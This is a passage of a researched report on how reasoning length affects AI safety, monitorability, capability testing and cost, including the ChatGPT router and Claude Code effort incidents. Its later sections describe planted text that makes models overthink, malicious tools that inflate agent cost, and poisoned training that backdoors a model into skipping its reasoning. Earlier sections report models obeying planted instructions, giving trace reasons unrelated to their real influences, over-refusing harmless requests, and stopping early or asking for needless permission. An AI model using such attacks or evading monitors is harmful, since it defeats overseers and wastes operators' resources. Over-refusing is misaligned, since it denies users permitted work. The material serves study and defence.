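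Zaremba and colleagues found a similar contrast. Requesting more compute usually made attacks less successful. But at every requested level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model thought longest than in typical cases. As with accuracy, an unusually long trace may reflect a problem without causing it.

There is better evidence that turning on thinking makes some agents less predictable. In Jia and colleagues' tests, two runs of the same task had the same outcome 90% to 99% of the time for most models without thinking, and 65% to 94% of the time with it. An agent can therefore resist a planted instruction in one run and obey it in the next.

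Averaging several attempts makes errors smaller and more consistent. With *E* attempts, the variance falls to 1/*E* of its original size and the bias stays the same. If a model's error is 0.20, with 0.05 from bias and 0.15 from variance, four attempts reduce the variance to about 0.04 and the total to about 0.09. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this pattern on science questions but noted that averaging is impractical for most agents, which can't undo their actions and try again.

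The researchers expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. But their tasks had clear right answers and left little room for a faulty reward. They warn that if training rewards the wrong thing, consistent errors could dominate as models become more capable.

### Thinking about the right thing

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from differences in the information the models had and how they were trained. Extra thinking helped when the model knew a clear rule, or when it had to combine several pieces of information to recognize the harm. It helped little when the rule was vague. A model trained on faulty rewards may use the extra thinking to look for a shortcut, and one trained to solve every problem it is given may never consider whether to refuse.

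Whether more thinking makes a model safer also depends on what it thinks about. *RAPO* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning concerned safety. On the simplest of three levels of attack, the model wrote an average of 371 thinking tokens and the attack worked 9% of the time. On the most complex level, it wrote 1,096 tokens, mostly about how to do the task, and the attack worked 58% of the time. At that level, safety made up 24.8% of the reasoning when the model refused and 6.4% when the attack succeeded.

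These percentages don't prove that reasoning about safety causes refusals, because a model that is already going to refuse will write more about safety. Wei and colleagues therefore trained models to match their safety reasoning to the complexity of the request. The model first learns to begin its trace with a paragraph about safety. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for making that paragraph only as detailed as the request requires, for refusing harmful requests, and for helping with harmless ones. The training lowered the success rate of one set of attacks on a version of DeepSeek's reasoning model from 68.7% to 5.6%.

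Ri and colleagues retested the method on their four models and counted refusals of harmless requests as well:

| Model | Complied with harmful requests | Refused harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% to 34.7% | 6.0% to 35.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% to 17.7% | 21.2% to 49.9% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% to 55.4% | 38.5% to 53.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 26.5% to 44.0% | 44.9% to 67.5% |

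Two models became much safer but much less helpful, and the other two got worse on both measures. The test used unusually difficult harmful requests, so the absolute rates are higher than in many other tests. Still, the results suggest that the training often made models more suspicious without making them better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

### What a controller's objective leaves out

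Even if thinking reliably reduced errors, a controller would have to know which errors matter. Suppose that thinking longer costs 0.5 and lowers the chance of an error from 5% to 3%. If an error costs 100, the extra thinking saves 2 on average, so it is worth buying. If an error costs 1, it saves only 0.02 and isn't. More generally, thinking pays if

(*e*₀ − *e*₁)*H* > *c*

where *e*₀ and *e*₁ are the chances of an error without and with the extra thinking, *H* is the harm an error does, and *c* is the cost of thinking. In this example, the harm has to exceed 25.

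The theory of the value of computation allows for this, because the utility of an action can include any harm it does, but controllers' training rewards usually leave harm out. ARES and PORA, for example, learn from results and computation, with no separate weight for the damage a mistake could do. A controller trained on success and tokens alone would treat the two errors in the example alike. It would also ignore harm that doesn't affect the task's score, such as deleting a file that no test checks.

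Zaremba and colleagues point out that a developer can raise test-time compute for high-stakes uses without retraining the model. Xu's survey of agent systems applies a similar idea to single steps, and adds the option of asking a person to approve an action. Asking takes the person's time, and people make mistakes too. The table adds this option to the example, assuming that it costs 2 and leaves a 0.5% chance of an error. Each entry is the average total cost, so lower is better:

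| Harm from an error | Act at once | Think longer | Ask a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 2.01 |
| 50 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 5.00 | 3.50 | 2.50 |

With these numbers, the agent should act at once when the harm is below 25, think longer when it is between 25 and 60, and ask when it is above 60. An agent that can only choose how long to think would be unable to ask, which is the best option for its most dangerous steps.

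RAPO adjusts thinking to risk, but it measures risk by how complex or disguised a request is, not by how much damage could follow. A plainly worded request falls in the lowest category even if it could lead to a disaster. RAPO also rates whole requests, but an agent working on a harmless request may still reach a step it can't undo.

A controller that weights errors by harm can still choose badly if it assumes that thinking always reduces them. On the banking tasks with planted instructions, Nemotron obeyed those instructions 6% of the time without thinking and 51% of the time with it. If obeying counts as a loss of 100, the average loss is 6 for acting at once and 51.5 for thinking first, including 0.5 for the thinking itself. A controller that added thinking before every dangerous step would make this agent much less safe. The loss from asking a person would be 2.5 under the same assumptions,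 but only if the agent asks. For steps such as payments, the harness can require approval every time, so that asking doesn't depend on the model's reasoning.

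## How thinking time affects monitoring and risk testing

A person approving an agent's payment can judge it better after reading the agent's reasons for it. The reasoning trace often contains those reasons, and a longer trace usually explains them more fully. Thinking time also affects the results of tests that developers run before releasing a model, because an agent that runs out of tokens can look less capable than it is.

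### Measuring monitorability

Monitorability is how well an observer can tell from a reasoning trace what a model is doing and why. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 tests of it across 24 environments. In each, one model does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. The monitor sees only the trace, only the actions and final answer, or everything.

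In some tests, researchers change the model's input, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor must detect whether the hint influenced the answer. Other tests use problems with few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires certain theorems, and the monitor must identify the steps the model took. In the rest, the monitor must predict a property of the output that researchers can check, such as whether code cheats on its tests.

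The score multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

TPR is how often the monitor flags cases that have the property, and TNR is how often it clears cases that don't. A monitor with a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 80% scores 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8). One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

The tests with hints need an adjustment because a model sometimes gives the hinted answer without being influenced by the hint. Suppose it picks a certain wrong answer 20% of the time without a hint and 50% of the time with a hint pointing to it. About 40% of the answers that match the hint would then have occurred anyway, and the monitor shouldn't be penalized for failing to blame the hint for them. OpenAI runs each version 30 times, so a gap of ten points can easily arise by chance even if the true rate is 20% in both.

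Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that such false effects had distorted one of their earlier results. Monitorability seemed to fall late in a training run because the hints had almost stopped affecting the model by then, which left little influence for the monitor to detect. They now use 60% of the runs to decide whether a hint has an effect and score the monitor on the other 40%.

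A trace can be easy to monitor without recording everything. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that leaves out 2 × 2 = 4 while doing a long multiplication. This trace isn't completely faithful, because it doesn't fully match the computation behind the answer, but a monitor that can fill in the missing step can still follow it.

### Longer traces and smaller models

OpenAI found that models generally became easier to monitor as they thought longer. In almost every case, reading the reasoning trace also worked much better than reading only the actions and answers. Because the researchers raised the effort setting on the same tests, harder tasks are unlikely to explain the improvement. But in tests that use hints, they score only the questions where the hint changes the model's answer, and those questions may differ between effort settings.

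A developer can also get a longer trace by using a smaller model. A large model does more computation for each token, so it may be able to do internally what a small one has to write down. To test this, OpenAI trained models whose initial training compute differed by a factor of up to about 100, gave them the same reinforcement learning, and ran each at many effort settings. A small model at high effort could be about as capable as a larger one at low effort, and easier to monitor.

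OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for the extra computation, and sometimes slight loss of ability, that comes with this choice. For example, if the small model uses a fifth as much computation per token as the large one but needs eight times as many tokens to do equally well, it uses 60% more computation in total. The user may also wait longer, which OpenAI's comparison leaves out. OpenAI trained each size only once, and one of the middle sizes didn't fit the trend, so the size of the tax is uncertain.

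Asking a follow-up question may take less compute. After the model answers, the developer asks whether it used the hint or did anything suspicious, and the monitor also reads the reasoning trace the model writes before replying. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, this improved monitorability, especially at low effort, and the new traces helped more than the replies. A developer can save these questions for important steps. For a payment, the developer has to ask after the agent proposes it and before the harness carries it out.

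### When training shortens the trace

Length penalties save money by removing text, some of which an observer may need. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues tested this on three small open models in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026). They trained each model in three ways: with a hard limit on length, with Aggarwal and Welleck's method of requesting a length, and with a reward for being shorter than other answers to the same question.

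In one test, the models learned a user's opinions before giving advice. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, although some traces were up to 70% shorter. Even the shortest traces tended to begin by summarising the user's views. The other test used medical questions with a misleading sentence added, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a wrong answer. Most trained models lost 0.1 or less, but all three lost more than 0.2 when the prompt requested only 512 tokens, with Qwen3-4B falling from 0.87 to 0.62.

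The loss depended more on how much training had shortened a model's traces than on their final length. At the 512-token setting, Olmo3-7B wrote longer traces than a version of Qwen3-8B trained with a hard limit, yet it scored 0.49 to Qwen's 0.83. A rule setting a minimum trace length would therefore miss some of the damage.

The monitor failed on the two models for different reasons. When Qwen3-8B gave the suggested wrong answer at the shortest setting, the monitor classified 40% of its responses as ignoring the misleading sentence, compared with 6% before training. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the colleagues' opinion but presented it as support for a medical argument, so the monitor had no evidence that the opinion had caused the answer.

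Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured whether a trace helps another model predict how the first will answer a similar question. If the prediction is right with probability *a*₀ without the trace and *a*₁ with it, the score is

(*a*₁ − *a*₀) / (1 − *a*₀)

so an improvement from 70% to 80% scores 33%. This measure of faithfulness fell in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and training setting, mainly because the models' answers had become less consistent. The original Olmo3-7B based its diabetes predictions almost entirely on a patient's glucose level. After training, its traces still presented high glucose as the main risk, but its answers no longer reliably followed it. Even a perfectly honest explanation can't predict an answer that changes from run to run.

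Shorter traces don't always have this effect. Rewarding Qwen3-8B for relative brevity cut its traces by 65% and raised its faithfulness score from 29.8% to 33.1%. All these results come from small models answering single questions, so they don't show how much an observer would lose over an agent's whole trajectory.

### A recent model that writes less

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a much larger model. Monitorability again rises with trace length, but Astra scores below the older GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra's shorter traces, which are sometimes empty. At medium effort, Astra's traces are substantially shorter than Sol's, so the gap looks larger when comparing the models at the same effort setting than at the same trace length.

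On two tests, Astra remained harder to monitor even when its traces were as long as Sol's. In these cases, the change in the input affected Astra's answers, but Astra gave a reason in its trace that seemed unrelated to the change. A monitor could learn more from Astra's actions and final answers than from Sol's, but a monitor that could see everything generally did worse with Astra.

Astra can also do more than Sol without writing out its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured Astra's time horizon on competition mathematics without a reasoning trace. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes at a given success rate, here 50%. According to the system card, the horizon was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol, though Astra may have seen some of the problems in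 training. This computation leaves no text, as with networks that loop their layers, so a short trace doesn't necessarily mean that the model made a simple decision.

Outside observers may have even less reasoning to read. When AISI tested Astra on long simulated cybersecurity tasks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing. In such a case, a monitorability score based on the full trace is a poor guide to what a customer can detect.

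### Putting a price on legibility

A controller that maximises reward minus a penalty for thinking gains no reward from text that helps only an observer. A designer could add a term for legible traces to the objective, but its weight would be hard to set. Too low a weight would change nothing, and too high a weight would make the agent write long explanations of trivial steps.

One way is to estimate how much harm the extra text prevents. Suppose an agent causes harm *H* with probability *e* on each task, and catching the problem in time prevents a share *s* of it. A longer trace raises the monitor's chance of catching it from *M*₀ to *M*₁ but may also change its rate of false alarms from *F*₀ to *F*₁, each of which costs *A* to review. If *e* is small, the longer trace is worth writing when

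*esH*(*M*₁ − *M*₀) − *A*(*F*₁ − *F*₀) > *C*₁ − *C*₀

where *C*₀ and *C*₁ are the costs of the two traces, after subtracting any benefit to the task itself.

Suppose an agent causes $5,000 of harm on one task in 1,000, and catching it prevents half of that harm. If a longer reasoning trace raises the monitor's detection rate from 60% to 80%, the trace prevents an average of 50 cents of harm per task. If it also raises the false alarm rate from 2% to 3%, and each false alarm costs $10 to review, the extra reviews cost 10 cents per task. The longer trace is then worth generating if it adds less than 40 cents to the cost of a task. If harm is ten times rarer, the trace prevents only 5 cents of harm per task, which is less than the cost of the extra reviews, so it isn't worth generating even if it's free.

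Monitorability tests can estimate the detection and false-alarm rates, but g-mean² alone is not enough to set the penalty on thinking time. A monitor that catches 90% of problems and clears 80% of harmless tasks has the same g-mean² as one that catches 80% and clears 90%. On 10,000 harmless tasks, the first monitor raises 2,000 false alarms and the second raises 1,000. The developer would also have to measure both rates at each effort setting, on the tasks the agent does in practice.

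The other quantities are harder to measure. Serious harm should be rare, so ordinary use provides few examples, and tests that provoke bad behaviour don't show how often it occurs in ordinary use. The value of *s* depends on whether someone reads the warning before the action takes effect. If the monitor runs only once a day, *s* may be close to zero for the deletion of a file with no backup.

Where the designer puts the new term also matters. A separate controller can use it to choose an effort setting or a smaller model without rewarding any particular wording. But if the term is part of the model's training reward, the model might learn to produce wording that the monitor rates well. Guan and colleagues write that OpenAI tries to avoid strong training pressure on the trace to keep it informative.

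### Token budgets in tests for dangerous abilities

How closely an agent needs watching depends partly on what it can do. Developers and governments therefore test models for dangerous abilities, usually with a limit on tokens, steps, time or money. A failure may mean that the model can't do the task, or that it needed a higher limit.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, set a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so many people could afford it.

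Such token budgets include both the history an agent re-reads and the text it writes. An agent that reads 100,000 tokens at every call uses 50 million in 500 calls, even if it hardly thinks. A larger budget therefore mainly allows more steps.

Success rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. If the pattern continued, reaching 40% would take about 180 million tokens. Testing only at 2 million would miss most of this ability, and even testing at 50 million wouldn't show where it levels off.

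Token limits affect long tasks most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the successful runs that used the fewest tokens on 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, an independent evaluator. The number of tokens needed grew roughly as human working time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens.

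Time horizons depend on the token budget. AISI estimates that the best models' horizon at an 80% success rate rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models also gained more from the larger budget, so the upward trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million. Testing with a small budget can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

The 14-hour estimate is less certain than the direction of the change because it extrapolates beyond the longest task in this set, which AISI puts at 12 hours. Two recent models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, already solved nearly all of the longest tasks with 2.5 million tokens, so longer tasks are needed to measure what a larger budget adds for such models.

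### Where larger budgets help

The gains from larger token budgets vary by subject. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models on software, mathematics, medicine and general knowledge, with 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. They also drew on AISI's cybersecurity data. Results in mathematics and on one set of software tasks kept improving well beyond the usual budgets. AISI reports that every model's results on a set of health conversations levelled off within the usual budget. It also cites METR results suggesting that the gains may not continue on all software tasks.

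The main experiments kept the effort setting high and allowed up to 16,000 thinking tokens per call, regardless of the total budget, so they show the benefit of longer runs and repeated attempts, not of longer thinking at each step. The models could submit up to 999 answers, and in one version they learned after each answer whether it was correct. This feedback helped most on general-knowledge questions and SWE-Bench Pro. It is realistic for an attacker who can see at once whether an attempt worked, but not for one who has no way to check.

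More steps helped only up to a point in *DeskCraft* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on ordinary work in programs for tasks such as video editing and 3D design. Kimi K2.6, which was allowed up to 300 steps, solved 17.0% of tasks within 25 steps, 34.3% within 100, 34.9% within 150 and 35.7% within 181. It solved no more after step 200. The paper reports that the agent solved 13 more tasks after step 100, although the percentages imply only five or six of the 386 standard tasks. On either count, a limit of 100 steps would have missed few of the tasks the agent could solve, while a limit of 25 would have missed about half.

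The researchers calculated these figures by checking when each run succeeded. An agent that knew it had only 25 steps might have worked differently, as Lamb and colleagues' trained models did when their budgets were tight. The score at 25 steps may therefore be lower than an agent would get if it knew its limit.

Starting over helped Kimi K2.6 more than continuing past 100 steps. On a sample of the standard tasks, a single run succeeded 28.7% of the time, and at least one of six runs succeeded on 45.6% of tasks. Repeated attempts matter for dangerous abilities because one success may be enough to do harm. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 64%. An average score of 5% would therefore understate the risk, unless failed attempts alert the victim or make later attempts harder.

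### Reporting and choosing a test budget

OpenAI describes the ability tests in Astra's system card as a lower bound on what the model can do, and says that longer runs, among other changes, could reveal more. Readers also need to know the limits on each run and whether the score was still rising when the test ended. In March 2026, AISI noted that some organisations reported their limits on tokens, steps, cost and time, but not consistently. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores over a range of budgets and comparing models at the same budgets.

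Testers still have to decide how high to set the limit. AISI is working on a "minimum informative budget", found by raising the limit until raising it further no longer helps the model solve harder tasks. Irregular proposes using the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. As the limit rises, this figure tends to fall at first because more runs have time to finish, then rise as the extra money goes to runs that were already failing.

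A model may succeed more often with a higher spending limit, even if each success costs more. Suppose ten attempts with a limit of $5 per attempt cost $45 in total and three succeed, for $15 per success. With a $50 limit, ten attempts cost $300 and four succeed, for $75 per success. The lower limit gives a better idea of what an attacker with many similar targets would choose, but the higher one matters more if a single success could be disastrous.

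### Rules based on training compute

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need closer attention. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Running the finished model for longer doesn't change its training compute. AISI estimated that a token budget 20 times as large made the time horizon about seven times as long without further training. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that growing use of test-time compute could undermine such rules.

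A common reply is that training compute is only a first filter for identifying developers who should run more detailed tests. The EU can also designate models below the threshold. AISI found that newer models gain more from large budgets, which suggests that training still affects how much a long run can achieve, although newer models differ in more than their training compute.

A threshold for test-time compute would be harder to apply than one for training compute, because users choose how much test-time compute to use after release and can divide a task among many runs. A rule could instead require developers to test at several stated budgets, including one that a well-funded attacker could afford. Developers would need to update these tests as prices fall. If the price of a token halved every year, a run that costs $1,000 today would cost $125 on the same model in three years.

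## Failures of the controls and attacks on them

Developers who test a model at a stated budget know roughly how much it could think. Ordinary users often don't, because the provider chooses the default effort setting or runs a router, and can change either for millions of people at once. OpenAI and Anthropic both made such changes in 2025 and 2026 and later reversed them. Outsiders can also plant text that makes a model think far longer than it needs to, or tamper with its training so that it skips thinking.

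### The router in ChatGPT

OpenAI began releasing GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describe it as a single system that switches automatically. A router used the context of the conversation to choose between a fast model and a reasoning model. Paying users could also select the reasoning model themselves.

GPT-5's router was out of action for part of launch day, and the model "seemed way dumber" as a result, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote the next day in a post reproduced by Willison (2025). He said OpenAI was also adjusting the point at which the router switched to reasoning. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) reports that he also answered complaints on Reddit.

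Users had noticed the worse answers but could not easily tell whether the router was broken or the model was weak. Altman promised to make it clearer which model was answering. After a user backlash (Goldman, 2025, *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*), OpenAI began letting users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" on August 12.

In December 2025, OpenAI removed the router for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan, so they got the fast model unless they asked for thinking. OpenAI said it wanted to maximise choice. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), which summarises a WIRED report, gives a different reason. The router had raised the use of reasoning models among free users from less than 1% to 7%, but fewer people used ChatGPT each day, apparently because they preferred speed to better answers. Gizmodo's *OpenAI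 Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* presents the change as a way to save money.

These explanations are compatible. If a reasoning answer costs ten times as much as a fast one, raising its share of messages from 1% to 7% increases the average cost by about half. If users disliked waiting more than the router's designers had assumed, the router was giving them slow, reasoned answers when they would have preferred fast ones.

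OpenAI moved automatic switching into a settings menu in March 2026. The Decoder reports that many users had found the router opaque. In September 2026, OpenAI retired automatic switching for Plus and Pro, its main paid plans for individuals, so those users now choose when ChatGPT should think longer.

A manual setting can also go wrong without users knowing. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI deliberately shortened thinking at two of ChatGPT's settings, Standard and Light. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it also shortened thinking at the Extended setting by mistake and didn't restore it until February 4, 25 days later. OpenAI doesn't explain how it found the error.

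### Sensitive conversations

On September 2, 2025, OpenAI said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon also use its router to send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. It explained that reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently in its tests and were harder to manipulate. A user in crisis is also unlikely to switch to a better model.

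Later that month, users noticed ChatGPT switching models during emotional conversations. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that OpenAI was testing the system. He said it switched models one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. The Decoder reports that ChatGPT didn't notify users of a switch, and that users had identified a stricter model called "gpt-5-chat-safety". They objected to both the stricter answers and the lack of notice.

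Turley described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", which is much broader than acute distress. But even a trigger limited to acute distress would switch many people who didn't need it. Suppose one message in 1,000 shows acute distress, and the detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 messages, it would switch 90 correctly and 999 by mistake. These mistakes may be acceptable if a switch does little harm, but users can't judge that if they don't know when it happens.

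On October 3, OpenAI began sending these messages to its fast model, GPT-5 Instant, which it had trained to respond to distress as well as the reasoning model did. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that OpenAI's work with more than 170 mental health experts reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. So the router's original advantage came at least partly from differences in training that didn't depend on longer thinking. OpenAI kept automatic switching for safety when it retired the ordinary router in 2026.

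### The default in Claude Code

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2026 with effort set to high by default. On March 4 it lowered the default to medium. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks.

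Accounts differ on how openly Anthropic made the change. Knowledge Space's *Claude Adaptive Thinking & Effort Control* calls it silent and says no changelog entry mentioned it. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reports that an Anthropic spokesperson said the changelog did list it. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, wrote on the forum Hacker News as bcherny that a dialog had told users about the change and let them opt out. One user replied that they had learned of it only when output quality collapsed, and that they lost about a day of work as a result.

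The best-known evidence of a decline came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, who analysed 6,852 sessions containing 234,760 tool calls. Claw Times, citing The Register, reports that the number of times Claude read code before editing fell from 6.6 to 2. A script that caught Claude stopping early, avoiding responsibility or asking for unnecessary permission was never triggered before March 8, but was then triggered about ten times a day until the end of the month.

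Her data show a change in behaviour but don't show that the new default caused it. She reported that thinking had fallen by about 67% by late February, before Anthropic lowered the default. Cherny replied that Anthropic had stopped showing the thinking to users in February, so the stored transcripts no longer contained it. That could explain the apparent fall in thinking, but not the fall in reading, because hiding the thinking doesn't remove tool calls from the transcripts. Adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how much to think, also arrived in February and may have contributed.

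Anthropic's investigation found three separate problems:

| Change | In effect (2026) | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered the default effort from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Shorter waits and lower token use | Users found Claude less capable |
| Cleared old thinking when a user returned after an hour | March 26 to April 10 | Faster, cheaper restarts | A bug kept clearing it at every turn, so Claude forgot why it had acted |
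| Told Claude to write less between tool calls and in final answers | April 16 to April 20 | Less wordy output | Scores on one coding test fell by 3% |

The second problem also made Claude Code more expensive to use, because removing thinking from the history made the cached copy of that history unusable. Anthropic thinks this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

The complaints seemed inconsistent because the changes overlapped and affected different users (InfoQ, *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, 2026). Neither Anthropic's staff nor its tests reproduced the problems at first. Two unrelated experiments hid the bug, which took more than a week to track down.

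A single user would also struggle to prove a decline. If an agent's success rate fell from 80% to 70%, a standard test would need about 290 tasks from before the change and 290 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. For a fall to 77%, it would need about 2,900 of each. A heavy user with thousands of logged sessions, like Laurenzo, can therefore detect declines that most users can't.

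Claude could think too little even on high effort, so the default wasn't the only cause. In another reply, Cherny examined five transcripts from a user on high effort. Claude had written no reasoning in the turns where it invented details such as a version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suggested turning adaptive thinking off. The user did so and reported similarly poor results, so too little thinking may not have fully explained them. Anthropic's later account doesn't mention the missing reasoning on high effort.

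Fortune (2026) reports that some users cancelled their subscriptions and others felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response. Some suspected that the company was short of computing power, but it denied reducing quality to cope with demand. Anthropic called the lower default the wrong tradeoff, set the default to high or above for all models, and reset subscribers' usage limits. It also promised to have more staff use the public version, and to test changes more broadly and release them gradually when they might reduce capability.

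Most users had stayed on medium even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but that doesn't mean they preferred it. Many may never have compared it with the alternative, and Nolan reports that some subscribers using Claude's desktop app couldn't change the setting.

### Text that makes a model think too long

An attacker can exploit a model's tendency to think longer about some inputs than others. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) studied text planted in material, such as a web page, that a model reads while answering a user's question. The text leads the model into long, irrelevant reasoning, but the final answer stays correct, so the user has little reason to suspect anything. If the application charges a flat fee, its operator pays for the extra tokens.

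Thinking tokens increased up to 46-fold on one set of factual questions, up to 12- or 13-fold on two other sets of questions, and up to 2.7-fold with planted images. These are maximums, so a typical attack may do less. If a model normally thinks for 500 tokens, that costs about one cent and takes 11 seconds at the price of $25 per million tokens and the speed of 47 tokens a second used earlier. A 46-fold increase, to 23,000 tokens, raises this to 58 cents and about eight minutes. Long responses can also delay other people's requests on the same machines.

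In an agent, one long thought delays every step that follows. If the thought stays in the history, re-reading it from the cache over 50 more calls would double its cost at the same prices. In a 2026 update to their paper, Kumar and colleagues also tested coding agents, including Codex and Claude Code, by planting text in files the agents read. The number of thinking tokens rose by up to 17 times according to their abstract, or 12.7 times according to their introduction.

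An attack on an agent can also add steps instead of lengthening a single thought. *Clawdrain* (2026) describes research as shifting from attacks on single responses to attacks on whole agents. In *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026), a malicious tool led agents to make long series of calls that multiplied the cost of a request by up to 658 and produced more than 60,000 tokens. The agents still completed their tasks, and standard monitors often missed the attack. The tests used a simulator with fixed tool responses and simple tasks that needed one tool, so the increase could be quite different in a real product.

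Delay can matter more than money when the agent controls a machine. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) shows that text in view of a robot's camera can slow the model controlling the robot, although arbitrary text doesn't reliably do so. A correct decision can then come too late, as in the real-time games described earlier.

### Training that makes a model skip its thinking

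An attacker who can add examples to a model's training data can cause the opposite effect by teaching the model to answer without thinking whenever a hidden trigger appears in the input. *To Think or Not to Think*, a 2025 paper that shares its short title with the study of trace length discussed earlier, measures how often the trace is empty when the trigger is present and how often the model reasons normally when it is absent. If both rates are high, ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the tampering, because they don't contain the trigger.

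The survey *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025) notes that the affected answers are often faster but less reliable. A monitor that checks for harmful or inconsistent reasoning has no reasoning to check, and an alarm for high token use doesn't go off because the model is using fewer tokens.

Many models skip thinking on easy questions by design, so an empty trace doesn't prove an attack. The invented details in Claude Code also came from turns without reasoning, and nobody suggested tampering in that case. Whatever the cause, an operator who finds an empty trace before a risky action can have the model try again with thinking required. But a tampered model may skip thinking again, so a different model or a person would be a more independent check.

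### Comparing the defences

A hard cap on thinking tokens is the simplest protection against very long thoughts, but it also cuts off some useful ones. Suppose an agent normally thinks for 500 tokens at a step, and 5% of steps need more than 2,000 even without an attack. A cap of 2,000 limits an attacker to four times the normal amount. But if each step independently has that 5% chance, the cap will cut off at least one useful thought in 92% of 50-step tasks. A cap of 8,000 would interrupt fewer thoughts but let an attacker use 16 times the normal amount.

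A token cap on each call doesn't limit the number of calls, so it does little against the attack in *Beyond Max Tokens*. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) count all input and output tokens across a task. They argue that prompt instructions and coarse limits aren't enough, and have the software around the model enforce the limit. In their experiments, this kept total token use within the limit and preserved the agent's performance on ordinary tasks. The method assumes that the attacker can't tamper with the enforcing software.

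A limit on total tokens is hard to set because legitimate tasks vary so much. Each call re-reads the earlier ones, so a task of a hundred calls can use about 90 times as many tokens as a task of ten. If one limit has to allow for the longer task, an attacker can make the shorter one use about 90 times its normal number of tokens before the limit stops it. Setting the limit by type of task would reduce how many tokens an attacker could add.

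A cap on the whole task can also help an attacker who wants the task to fail. If the agent has 100,000 tokens and one planted text makes it spend 23,000 on thinking, a few such texts can use up the budget before the work is done. A second cap of 8,000 tokens per call would limit each long thought to 8% of the total. When the agent reaches the overall limit, the harness could save the agent's work and ask the user whether to continue, which wastes less than ending the task.

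Filters are meant to remove planted text before the model reads it. Kumar and colleagues found that filters, safety classifiers and paraphrases of the input were largely ineffective or made the model worse at its task. The planted text can look harmless by itself, and filtering or paraphrasing may remove details the model needs for the task.

*Beyond Max Tokens* recommends comparing an agent's token use with what is normal for the task. If estimates of normal use are typically off by 36%, as with Smékal's cost formula, a 17-fold increase would stand out but a 30% increase wouldn't. The check would also flag a legitimate task that turns out to be unusually hard, so the operator would still have to decide whether to let it continue.

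| Defence | What it limits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on each call | One very long thought | Cuts off hard steps and allows any number of calls |
| Cap on the whole task | The total bill | An attacker can use up the budget and stop the task |
| Filtering or paraphrasing inputs | Some planted text | Misses harmless-looking text and can remove useful details |
| Comparison with normal use | Large increases | Misses small increases and flags hard tasks |
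| Requiring thinking before risky actions | Skipped thinking | Adds cost, and a tampered model may not comply |
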